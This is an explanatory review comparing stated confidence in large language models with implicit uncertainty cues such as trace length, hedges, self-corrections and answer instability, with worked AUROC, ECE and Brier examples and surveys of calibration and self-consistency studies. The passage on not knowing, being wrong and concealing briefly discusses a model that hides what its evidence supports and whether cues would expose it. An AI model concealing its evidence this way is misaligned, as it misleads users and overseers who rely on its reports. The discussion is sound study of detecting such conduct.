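# Implicit behavioural signals of model uncertainty versus explicitly stated confidence

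## Stated confidence, implicit cues and how each is scored

Large language models write fluent answers whether or not the answers are right, so people who rely on them need some sign of how far to trust a given answer. One sign is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. Another is how it answers, such as how long it reasons first or whether it gives the same reply when asked again. Researchers have compared how well these two signs predict errors. It is less clear whether either would expose a model that hides what it has worked out, or whether and how training on stated confidence affects the way a model answers.

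Suppose a user asks a model twice how many prime numbers lie between 100 and 150. On the first run, the model lists ten primes, counts them and answers "10, 95% sure". On the second, it makes the same list, then stops at 119, divides it by 7, writes "wait", goes back to check 133 and recounts. It writes six times as much text but ends with the same line. A user who sees the working might treat the two runs differently, but a user who sees only the final line has no reason to.

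### The signals

Stated confidence is a model's report of how likely its answer is to be right, given as a number or a phrase ("highly likely"), usually on request. An implicit cue is a feature of how the model answers that gives information about its uncertainty without stating it. An internal signal is a measurement that requires access to the model's workings, which outside users of commercial models often don't have.

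Implicit cues come from how a language model generates text. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software running the model picks one, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At zero it always picks the most probable one, and at higher values the same question can produce different text each time. Reasoning models are language models trained further to write out their working at length, in a reasoning trace, before the final answer.

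Five implicit cues matter most. Trace length is the number of tokens in the reasoning trace, and it might track doubt because a model that has not settled on an answer keeps working. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, set out to test that intuition. Response time depends largely on how many tokens the model writes, so it may carry similar information where a company hides the trace, although a busy server adds seconds too. Hedges are words that weaken a claim, such as "maybe" or "I think"; models learn from text in which people hedge what they doubt, and may have picked up the habit together with its occasion. Self-correction markers such as "wait" or "actually" announce a second look at an earlier step, and shaky steps presumably attract more second looks. Answer instability is how much the final answer varies when someone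 samples the same question repeatedly. If a model's probabilities are spread over several answers, repeated draws should land on different ones. (Semantic entropy, a refinement of this idea, groups answers by meaning so that rewordings do not count as disagreement.)

Papers define these categories differently. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) treats both hedging and numerical reports as verbalised confidence, and warns that both may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's real state. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) counts both token probabilities and consistency across samples as "implicit", although only consistency can be measured without access to the model's probabilities. A claim that implicit signals beat stated confidence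 may therefore rest on measurements that an ordinary user cannot make.

The internal signals described in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) include entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and the margin between the two most likely tokens. A model's stated confidence is only loosely related to such signals. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 with a confidence score derived from token probabilities, across four models. Each measure helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the other.

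### Scoring a signal

Researchers usually test a signal by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Here is an invented example with four answers.

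| Answer | Outcome | Stated confidence | Trace length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 95% | 400 tokens |
| B | right | 90% | 900 tokens |
| C | wrong | 90% | 1,200 tokens |
| D | wrong | 60% | 700 tokens |

Two right answers (A and B) and two wrong ones (C and D) make four pairs of one right and one wrong answer. On stated confidence, A ranks above both C and D, B ranks above D, and B ties with C, which counts as half. That is 3.5 out of 4, an AUROC of 0.875. On trace length, where a shorter trace counts as more confident, A again ranks above both wrong answers, while B ranks above C but below D. That is 3 out of 4, an AUROC of 0.75. The two signals fall short on different pairs, so combining them can help. Ranking by stated confidence and using trace length only to break ties gets all four pairs right.

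AUROC suits this comparison because it depends only on the order of the scores. A length of 900 tokens has no known equivalent as a probability. Phrases raise the same problem, since someone has to decide whether "almost certain" means 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. That choice changes any measure that depends on the values, but it does not change the order. Devic and colleagues prefer AUROC for this reason.

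The price is that AUROC ignores whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. If the model in the table had halved every figure it gave, its AUROC would still be 0.875. Calibration is the property that goes missing: a model is calibrated if, among the answers it marks 90%, nine in ten are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The analyst sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

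ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |share right in group g − average confidence in group g|

In the table, the one answer at 95% gives a gap of 0.05, the two at 90% (one right, one wrong) a gap of 0.40, and the one at 60% a gap of 0.60. The weighted average is about 0.36, which is very poor. The Brier score skips the grouping and averages the squared difference between each stated probability p and the outcome y, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

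Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

It is about 0.30 for the same four answers, and nearly all of that comes from the two confident errors. Lower is better for both measures.

A model can have a low ECE even when its stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. If a model gets 70% of its answers right and attaches "70%" to every one, all its answers fall into a single group with no gap between confidence and accuracy, so its ECE is zero. But every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Devic and colleagues compare this model with one that also gets 70% right but gives 60% confidence to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one. The second model separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, yet its ECE is 0.43. The Brier score, which reflects both properties, is slightly better for the second model (0.187 against 0.21). Lin, Lan and colleagues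 (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, trace the distinction to older work on forecasting, which separated reliability, whether stated confidence matches accuracy, from resolution, whether it distinguishes easy cases from hard ones.

Real models can also be better calibrated in one format but better at separating right from wrong answers in another. Devic and colleagues asked Skywork-OR1, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, to state its confidence on a set of medical questions in both phrases and numbers. The phrases had an ECE of 0.033 and an AUROC of 0.627, while the numbers had an ECE of 0.208 and an AUROC of 0.709. The phrases looked well calibrated mainly because the confidence they expressed clustered around the model's overall accuracy of about 63%. Which format is better depends on whether the user wants confidence that matches accuracy on average or a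 way to identify wrong answers.

Both measures can mislead. ECE depends on how the analyst chooses the groups, and Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which method scores better. They also warn that length can distort AUROC: if wrong answers tend to be longer, any score that rises with length will appear to detect errors. This matters for hedges and self-corrections because a longer trace has room for more of both.

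### Not knowing, being wrong and concealing

AUROC, ECE and the Brier score all compare a signal with whether the answer was right. An implicit cue might instead reveal that the model doesn't know the answer or is hiding something. Not knowing, being wrong and hiding something occur separately more often than a reader would expect from the word "uncertainty".

A model that does not know the answer can still guess correctly. Lin and colleagues distinguish two reasons for not knowing because they call for different responses. The model should ask what the user meant if the question is ambiguous, and look up the fact if it lacks one. A single confidence figure does not show which reason applies.

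Cues of doubt can only catch errors that the model is uncertain about. A model that has learned a common misconception may answer quickly, without hedging, and give the same false answer every time it is sampled. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that repeated sampling "can confidently reproduce a shared error", and concluded that agreement among samples should prompt outside checking, not replace it.

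Concealment means giving an answer, or a confidence, that differs from what the model's own evidence supports, in order to hide that evidence. A model that does this may not be uncertain at all, so there is little reason to expect it to show the cues of someone struggling with a hard question. It might show other cues, for instance if working out a false answer takes extra steps. A gap between what a model registers and what it reports can also occur without concealment. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* concerns errors that probes (small classifiers that read a model's hidden states) detect but stated confidence does not reflect, and a model could show such a gap because it reports its own state badly.

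Being wrong, not knowing and concealment each need a different kind of test. An answer key is enough to show that a model is wrong. To test for not knowing, the experimenter has to control what the model could know. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) does this with short stories that either do or do not contain enough evidence to settle a yes-or-no question. The model should sound certain when the evidence is sufficient and uncertain when it is not, whether by writing "might", declining to answer or giving a low score from 1 to 5. An answer key cannot identify concealment because it scores both a lie and an honest mistake as 0, so the experimenter needs to know what the model's evidence supported and that the model had some reason to hide it.

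### Response time and confidence in human psychology

Psychologists have compared people's stated certainty with their behaviour for well over a century. Peirce and Jastrow's *On Small Differences in Sensation* describes experiments from 1883 and 1884 in which the two men took turns judging tiny changes of pressure on a fingertip and rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 3. Over Peirce's 1,125 judgments, the error rate was 3% at confidence 3, 10% at 2, 18% at 1 and 38% at 0. The ratings carried some information, but their AUROC, counting pairs as above, is only about 0.64 because Peirce rated 63% of his judgments zero. Zero meant that it "seemed nonsensical to answer at all", yet he was right in 62% of those cases, where guessing would give 50%, so his answers held information that his ratings missed.

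The confidence reports also drifted. When Jastrow moved on to smaller differences in weight, practice made his judgments more accurate, but his confidence fell sharply. Cattell and Fullerton, in *The Psychophysics of Movement*, recommended recording confidence with each judgment but found it a poor basis for comparing people. In their experiments with lights, each observer's confidence matched their accuracy fairly well, but it did not indicate which observers were better.

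Response time seemed to offer a more objective measure. Cattell (1902), in *The time of perception as a measure of differences in intensity*, argued that observers cannot say with any certainty when two differences are equal, but an experimenter can time how long each takes to notice. Cattell needed 231 milliseconds to tell white from black and 311 to tell white from a light grey. Other early researchers studied hesitation in movement. Trow (1923), in *The Psychology of Confidence*, reviews the work of one who found that people usually draw figures faster and press harder when they feel certain. However, Trow listed speed of decision among the untrustworthy criteria for judging someone else's confidence.

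Much later work supports a real link between decision time and confidence. In *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time* (Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen, 2014), six people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and showed their certainty with the same eye movement that gave the answer. They were less certain when they decided more slowly, even among their errors. Difficulty might have explained both, so the experimenters slowed some decisions by briefly playing the motion backwards to cancel part of the evidence. Decisions took about 220 milliseconds longer on average and certainty dropped, but accuracy did not noticeably change. The experimenters propose that people use elapsed time as a proxy for difficulty.

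Slower answers can also be more accurate. Pew (1969), in *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic*, brought together experiments in which people answered under varying pressure to be quick. The logarithm of their odds of being right rose roughly linearly with response time. Both patterns can hold because slower answers tend to be wrong more often across questions of unequal difficulty, while extra time usually helps on any one question. A long reasoning trace may therefore mean that the model found the problem hard or that it caught a slip by checking its work.

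## What a stated confidence figure measures

Researchers ask models for a confidence figure in several ways. The simplest is to request a whole number from 0 to 100. They can also have the model choose from a list of phrases, often with a probability range beside each, such as "highly likely" for 80% to 90%. A third method is to request several candidate answers with a confidence for each, on the idea that naming the alternatives improves the estimate. Researchers can ask for the figure along with the question, or afterwards in a separate exchange where the model sees its own answer and rates it.

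### How much the wording matters

The format of a confidence rating can change which answers a model marks as doubtful. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models rate their answers once by choosing from ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and once with a number from 0 to 100. The models were Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3, and they answered without reasoning first. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions converted to multiple choice, and from the science and mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question.

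The rank correlation between the two formats (1 if they order the answers identically, 0 for no relation) ranged from only 0.03 to 0.51, but it would be near 1 if both drew on the same estimate. Neither format was consistently better. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o's phrases had an AUROC of 0.62 and its numbers 0.55, while on SimpleQA, Qwen 3's phrases had 0.56 and its numbers 0.63. Gemma 4's numbers failed on MMLU-Pro, where the model wrote "100" in 98.6% of its usable replies but only 60% of those answers were right.

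Reasoning models seem less sensitive to how the request frames the task. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four requests on four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. One asked only for an answer and a confidence, one asked the model to work step by step, one asked for a confidence at each step, and one asked for five best guesses with a confidence in each. Averaged over the models, accuracy and calibration barely differed between requests. Mei and colleagues attribute this to reasoning models working step by step even when not told to. They did not test confidence stated in phrases, so their results don't show whether reasoning models also rank their answers differently in words and in numbers.

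Some small models hardly vary their stated confidence. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked two small models to identify food in photographs degraded by blur, poor light and similar faults. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. This looked well calibrated when the model got about nine in ten answers right, but in very dark photographs its accuracy fell to 22% while its stated confidence was still 87%. With heavy motion blur, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.57, against 0.96 for the average probability of the tokens in its answer, although that comparison is based on only about seven wrong answers. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a readable figure for only one of five trial questions, even with the best of three prompt wordings. Ferdous suspects that Qwen2-VL-2B had learned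 a stock reply, but the full test used only one wording, which may partly explain the result.

### Confidence and the decision to commit

A confidence figure that tracks correctness poorly may still track something else, such as how readily the model stands by its answer, which Kumaran's main experiment tests. The design comes from animal research, in which a rat that has chosen between two options can wait for a possible reward or give up and start a new trial. Here, the model answers a question and then rates its confidence, with no hint that another decision will follow. Later it sees the question and its answer again, and either gives that answer to an imaginary user or abstains, which counts as "I don't know". The standard request tells the model to be cautious and warns that some questions have no correct option.

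Each rating can therefore be compared with two outcomes: whether the answer was right and whether the model stood by it. AUROC works for both. For abstention, it is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model committed to had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen answer it withheld. Kumaran defines the decision–truth gap as the difference:

Decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

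On MMLU-Pro, for example, GPT-4o's phrases predicted whether it would abstain (AUROC 0.76) better than whether its answer was correct (AUROC 0.62).

For comparison, Kumaran used the probability that the model gave to its chosen option, rescaled on separate questions so that it matched accuracy more closely. For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, this measure predicted correctness and abstention almost equally well (0.73 and 0.74). Four models and two question sets make eight combinations:

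| Signal | Range of gaps | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten phrases | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 (without Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro) |
| Calibrated token probabilities | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

Kumaran describes the gaps for token probabilities as near zero or negative in seven of the eight combinations, but six would be a fairer count, because the gaps on SimpleQA were +0.14 for Gemma 3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. The phrases still had the larger gap in every combination, though only narrowly for GPT-4o on SimpleQA. This contrast also held when Kumaran removed the warning from the request to commit or abstain. Removing it cut GPT-4o's abstentions on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the gap for phrases stayed positive in all eight combinations.

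Kumaran then ran the experiment on four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 in its reasoning mode) with phrases only, and added two harder question sets. One of these, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of expert-level questions and here required written answers. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16 across all 16. It was negative only for Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, at −0.08. For Gemini on the two easier sets, the gap was only about +0.05 and could be chance. Token probabilities are a weaker basis for comparison here, because a model that has just finished a long chain of reasoning usually assigns the next token a probability near 1, even if the reasoning included doubts. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could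 measure both.

### The rival reading

A positive gap can arise even when stated confidence reflects only the model's estimate of its chance of being correct. Suppose that estimate is poor, and the model states it and abstains whenever it is below 70%. The stated figure then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, because it determines when the model abstains. It predicts correctness less well, with an AUROC of, say, 0.65, so the gap is 0.35.

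Kumaran raises this objection and tries to answer it with a residual analysis, which uses linear regression to remove from each rating the part that token probabilities can predict, then tests what the remainder predicts. Token probabilities stand in for the model's evidence about the truth because they were the best guide to correctness in the four non-reasoning models. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of truth, the remainder is noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If stated confidence has a separate component tied to commitment, the remainder should predict abstention but not correctness. For the phrases, the remainder predicted abstention better than chance in all eight combinations (median AUROC 0.64) and correctness at about chance (0.49). When the regression instead removed from token probabilities the part that the phrases could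 predict, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

The argument depends on the assumption that the noise affects the report but not the decision. Suppose the token probabilities suggest a confidence of 60% on each of two questions, but the model's estimate drifts up to 75% on one and down to 45% on the other. The model reports each estimate and, with a threshold of 70%, commits only to the first answer. Subtracting the 60% leaves remainders of +15 and −15, which predict the decision perfectly but carry no information about which answer is right. Kumaran found this same pattern, but here it comes only from an error-prone estimate of whether each answer is right, which the report and the decision share. The residual analysis therefore rules out only a narrower rival explanation, in which the report adds noise of its own.

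Kumaran also gives weight to cases where the remainder predicted correctness worse than chance, meaning that answers with lower remainders were more often right. The arithmetic can produce this result when a model uses only a few confidence values. If the stated figure barely varies, the regression subtracts slightly more from answers with high token probabilities. Those answers are more often right, so right answers end up with lower remainders. The most extreme case is Gemma 4's near-constant "100" on MMLU-Pro, where the AUROC for correctness fell from 0.50 before the subtraction to 0.22 after it. A scale of ten phrases may produce a milder version of the effect.

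The dispute matters less to someone who relies on the figure. On either reading, some of the variation in stated confidence predicts whether the model will stick to its answer but not whether the answer is right.

### Two readouts of one internal state

Kumaran also used probes to read the hidden states of the two Gemma models just after each answer, before any mention of abstaining. In Gemma 4, the probes predicted the later decision to commit or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. The figures for Gemma 3 were similar (0.95 and 0.64). At the end of the question, before the answer options, a Gemma 4 probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68. The leaning towards committing or abstaining thus forms largely as the model reads the options and produces its answer.

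Kumaran then changed Gemma 4's hidden state while it was deciding whether to answer or abstain. The change was along the difference between the states that accompanied high and low stated confidence, excluding whatever that difference shared with token probabilities. Shifting the state towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. So the state behind the stated confidence can influence the decision, though an error-prone estimate of truth could have the same effect.

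*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found only a loose correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities, but it traced both to one internal state in Gemma 3. A probe of the hidden state just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token probabilities. Adding the hidden state to token probabilities explained another 27 percentage points of the variation in stated confidence, while adding token probabilities to the hidden state explained less than one more point. The two measures therefore look like partial readouts of one richer state, each missing some information that the other captures.

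A probe using that richer state separated Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for token probabilities. Even a complete report of the state would therefore have predicted errors poorly on these questions.

### What reasoning adds

Letting a model reason before it answers can make its stated confidence more informative. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave DeepSeek R1-32B, a reasoning model, 270 questions in general knowledge and mathematics. They controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting the trace off at a set point, or by adding the word "Wait" when the model began to finish early. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.56 with no reasoning and 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, while accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Stated confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers but fell to an average of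 about 80% for wrong ones.

Reasoning made stated confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, even when it barely improved the answers. On questions that only required recalling a fact, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%.

Podolak and Verma then tested whether DeepSeek's stated confidence contained information about its uncertainty that was missing from its reasoning traces. They gave the traces to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the possible answers and predicted which one DeepSeek would give. The more evenly GPT-4o-mini spread its prediction over the options, the more uncertain it rated the answer. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, these ratings had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. A model's confidence figure may therefore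 do little more than summarise the evidence already visible in its trace. If so, the figure is useful mainly to people who cannot read the trace. Cruder measures of the trace, such as its length, may contain some of the same information.

Some details of the test favoured the reader. Podolak and Verma had told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so its traces contain remarks such as "My confidence is high", which an outside reader can use directly. They also had GPT-4o-mini add the correct answer to its list of options. When DeepSeek's answer was wrong, the list could therefore include an option that the trace had never considered, which may have made the reader look more uncertain in just those cases. Although the reader did as well as DeepSeek overall, their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often gave low confidence to different answers.

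Podolak and Verma go further and conclude that a model has no usable sense of its uncertainty until it has written out the alternatives. Evidence from other models counts against the strongest form of that claim. Kumaran's four non-reasoning models wrote no reasoning, yet their token probabilities predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, while their stated figures reached at most 0.68. The models therefore had some information about likely errors before writing anything out, but their stated figures reflected little of it. Writing out the alternatives may work by putting that information into text, where the model can use it to produce a figure.

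### Overconfidence and deeper reasoning

Mei and colleagues seem to have found that reasoning has the opposite effect. The models they tested often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. For two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, they compared low, medium and high levels of reasoning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly improved, but confidence rose and the calibration error grew. Among questions that a model got wrong at every level, it grew by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

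The two studies are mostly compatible. Mei and colleagues measured calibration error, which can grow while AUROC stays the same. Their lowest setting also allowed some reasoning, whereas Podolak and Verma saw the largest gain between no reasoning and a few hundred tokens. DeepSeek had instructions not to overestimate its confidence, which may have held its figures down as the traces grew.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how critically it reads a reasoning trace. Mei and colleagues gave a finished trace to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for a new confidence in the original answer. A neutral request tended to make overconfidence worse. Asking the copy to look for flaws improved calibration for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been the best calibrated model overall, became more overconfident after rereading.

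Newer reasoning models still overstate their confidence on questions that are too hard for them. In Kumaran's experiment, Gemini 3 Flash got 91% of the multiple-choice SimpleQA questions right, with a calibration error of 0.02. On Humanity's Last Exam, it got 32% right, and its calibration error rose to 0.48. Qwen 3 in reasoning mode got 9% right on the same exam, with an error of 0.67. Both models' confidence phrases still had an AUROC of about 0.62 on those questions, so they were somewhat useful for choosing which answers to check first but were poor estimates of the probability that an answer was right.

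## Changing answers across repeated samples

A user who distrusts a model's stated confidence can also check an answer by asking the same question several times and seeing whether the answer changes. This works on any model that the user can sample at a temperature above zero, but each extra sample requires generating another full answer.

### Measuring the spread

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving A five times, B twice and C once. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer, which here is 5/8, or 0.625. It ignores how the other three samples divide. Entropy over the sampled answers takes them into account:

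Entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of samples that give a particular answer, and the sum runs over the different answers. In the example, the entropy is about 0.90 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all eight answers were the same and 2.08 if all eight were different. If the three minority answers had all been B, agreement would still be 0.625, but the entropy would fall to 0.66.

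Both measures require a rule for when two answers count as the same. Letters and numbers are easy to compare, but free text calls for semantic entropy. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) had a language model check whether two answers implied each other, and grouped them if they did. Semantic entropy measures how spread out the answers are across these groups. With ten samples per question, it had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the exact wording. Grouping errors can make a correct answer look doubtful, as happened when the method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998".

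Repeated sampling can reveal uncertainty that token probabilities don't show. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from Qwen2.5-7B on each of the 198 four-option questions in GPQA Diamond. The model wrote out its working before each answer. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the model usually gave its chosen letter a probability near 1, with median odds of at least 700 million to one over the next best letter. The answers vary because the model writes different working in different samples.

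### When disagreement is a warning

Using agreement as a sign of correctness assumes that a model gives varied answers when it is unsure. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) formulated testable versions of this assumption in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. The most practical version is that a right answer resembles the other samples more than a wrong answer does. This held widely across eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries. However, it is an average tendency, and a user needs to know how often it fails on single questions.

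In *When Models Hesitate*, a paper for the student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) measured changes in models' answers across repeated samples. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 130 prompts: 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a rule to obey, such as writing a sentence without digits. Each model answered each prompt five times at temperature 0.7, and the majority answer counted as final.

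| Five samples | Cases | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 421 | 40 (9.5%) |
| Any disagreement | 99 | 61 (61.6%) |

Rejecting every answer on which the samples disagreed would have caught 61 of the 101 errors but also discarded 38 correct answers. The samples all agreed on the other 40 errors, so no disagreement threshold could have caught them.

The AUROC of instability was 0.68 on the mathematics problems, 0.66 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.96 on the rule-following prompts. The last figure overstates how useful the method is. For those prompts, Arana and colleagues recorded only whether each sample obeyed the rule, so any disagreement meant that at least one sample had failed. Someone who can check the rule automatically does not need an uncertainty signal. They also report that semantic entropy did no better than plain entropy, but the results were all letters,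 numbers or pass-or-fail outcomes, so grouping answers by meaning could not add anything.

Answers can also vary because the question is unclear. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, give the example of who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some samples named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who took over then. Both answers were right for part of the year, so the disagreement came from the question rather than from missing knowledge. Nan and colleagues used a second model to classify which of these two causes explained each set of conflicting answers. Rewording the questions it classified as ambiguous sharply reduced the entropy of the answers, but rewording had little effect where it attributed the disagreement to missing knowledge.

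### The same wrong answer every time

The main counterexample to the assumption is a model that repeats one wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature zero and 15 more samples at 0.5 all meant the same thing. They then built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers mixed in with right ones. The errors were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a collection of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors but only 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The pattern was the same for all four models and both question sets they tried.

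A score near or below 0.5 largely follows from the definition. Self-consistent errors have almost no entropy, so a right answer can at best tie with them, and one that varies even slightly looks more doubtful. Detectors that do not compare samples also got worse, which is more telling. The score for a probe trained on Llama's hidden states fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the score for the probability Llama gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was correct fell from 0.76 to 0.63.

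Tan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be the kind that checking for agreement between samples misses.

The number of errors that count as self-consistent also depends on how many samples are drawn. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 90% of the time has a 59% chance of repeating it in all of five samples, but only a 21% chance of repeating it in all of 15. Some of the 40 unanimous errors in the study by Arana and colleagues might not have stayed unanimous with more samples.

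Tan and colleagues suspect that misconceptions in the training data are the cause, but have not established this. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation, an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy over five samples on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Farquhar and colleagues had excluded such cases from the start, saying that their method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

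Rewording a question can expose errors that repeating it does not. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked each question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they took the knowledge to be accessible but unevenly applied. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they took it to be absent or out of reach. They call this second kind of error "confabulation", though Farquhar and colleagues use that word for answers that vary arbitrarily. On a typical question where the knowledge was accessible, a Gemma model answered correctly with only 17% of the paraphrases and a Llama model with 13%. A majority vote over paraphrases would usually still be wrong, but the occasional different answer would show that there was a problem.

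### High agreement on hard questions

On difficult questions, high agreement may be a poor indicator of correctness. Bahuguna grouped the GPQA Diamond questions by agreement. In the highest-agreement group, Qwen2.5-7B's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama 3 8B's was right 28.6% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing and worse than in its lowest-agreement group.

This also affects majority voting, or self-consistency, in which a system draws several samples and returns the most common answer. Suppose each sample has a 30% chance of giving the right answer and a 40% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. A vote over many samples will then almost never return the right answer. Bahuguna found that voting over 64 samples was less likely than a single sample to give the right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still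 rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen, because the gains on the other questions were larger.

A bigger model can be more consistent without being more accurate. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from three sizes of GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model. The largest reached agreement of 0.8 or more on 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often but were about as accurate. The participants had not recorded exact model versions, but a smaller run with fixed versions again showed higher agreement at equal accuracy.

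Checking an answer with a different model helps to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Ding found more overlap when looking only at GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong. The two picked the same wrong option in 50% to 71% of cases, depending on the Claude model, against 27% to 38% expected by chance, though each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions. These findings are compatible because Tan and colleagues also count questions that the second model answered correctly. A second model often disagrees with the first one's errors, but its agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake.

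### Option order and lucky guesses

In a multiple-choice test, a model may repeat an answer partly because it favours or avoids certain positions in the list. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions by drawing 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two shuffled orders. A model that chooses by content should settle on the same content in all three orders. GPT-4.1 did so on 56% of the questions and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Shuffling also lowered accuracy from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 50% to 29% for mini, though with so few questions these drops could be due to chance. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time regardless of its content, compared with the 25% expected if choices were spread evenly.

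High agreement on a letter can therefore overstate a model's certainty about the answer. A tester can guard against this by shuffling the options before each sample and counting agreement by the content of the chosen option, so that a preference for a position appears as disagreement.

Guessing also limits how well agreement can separate right answers from wrong ones, and Althoubi (2026) calculates this limit in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random. No signal drawn from its output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of its usable GPQA Diamond answers right, which on this assumption means that 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. A perfect signal would rank every known answer above every error, but would rank lucky guesses above errors only half the time,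 giving an AUROC of 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 0.735. The observed AUROC of 0.605 for agreement is still poor, but the realistic maximum was well below 1.

### Reasoning and concentrated errors

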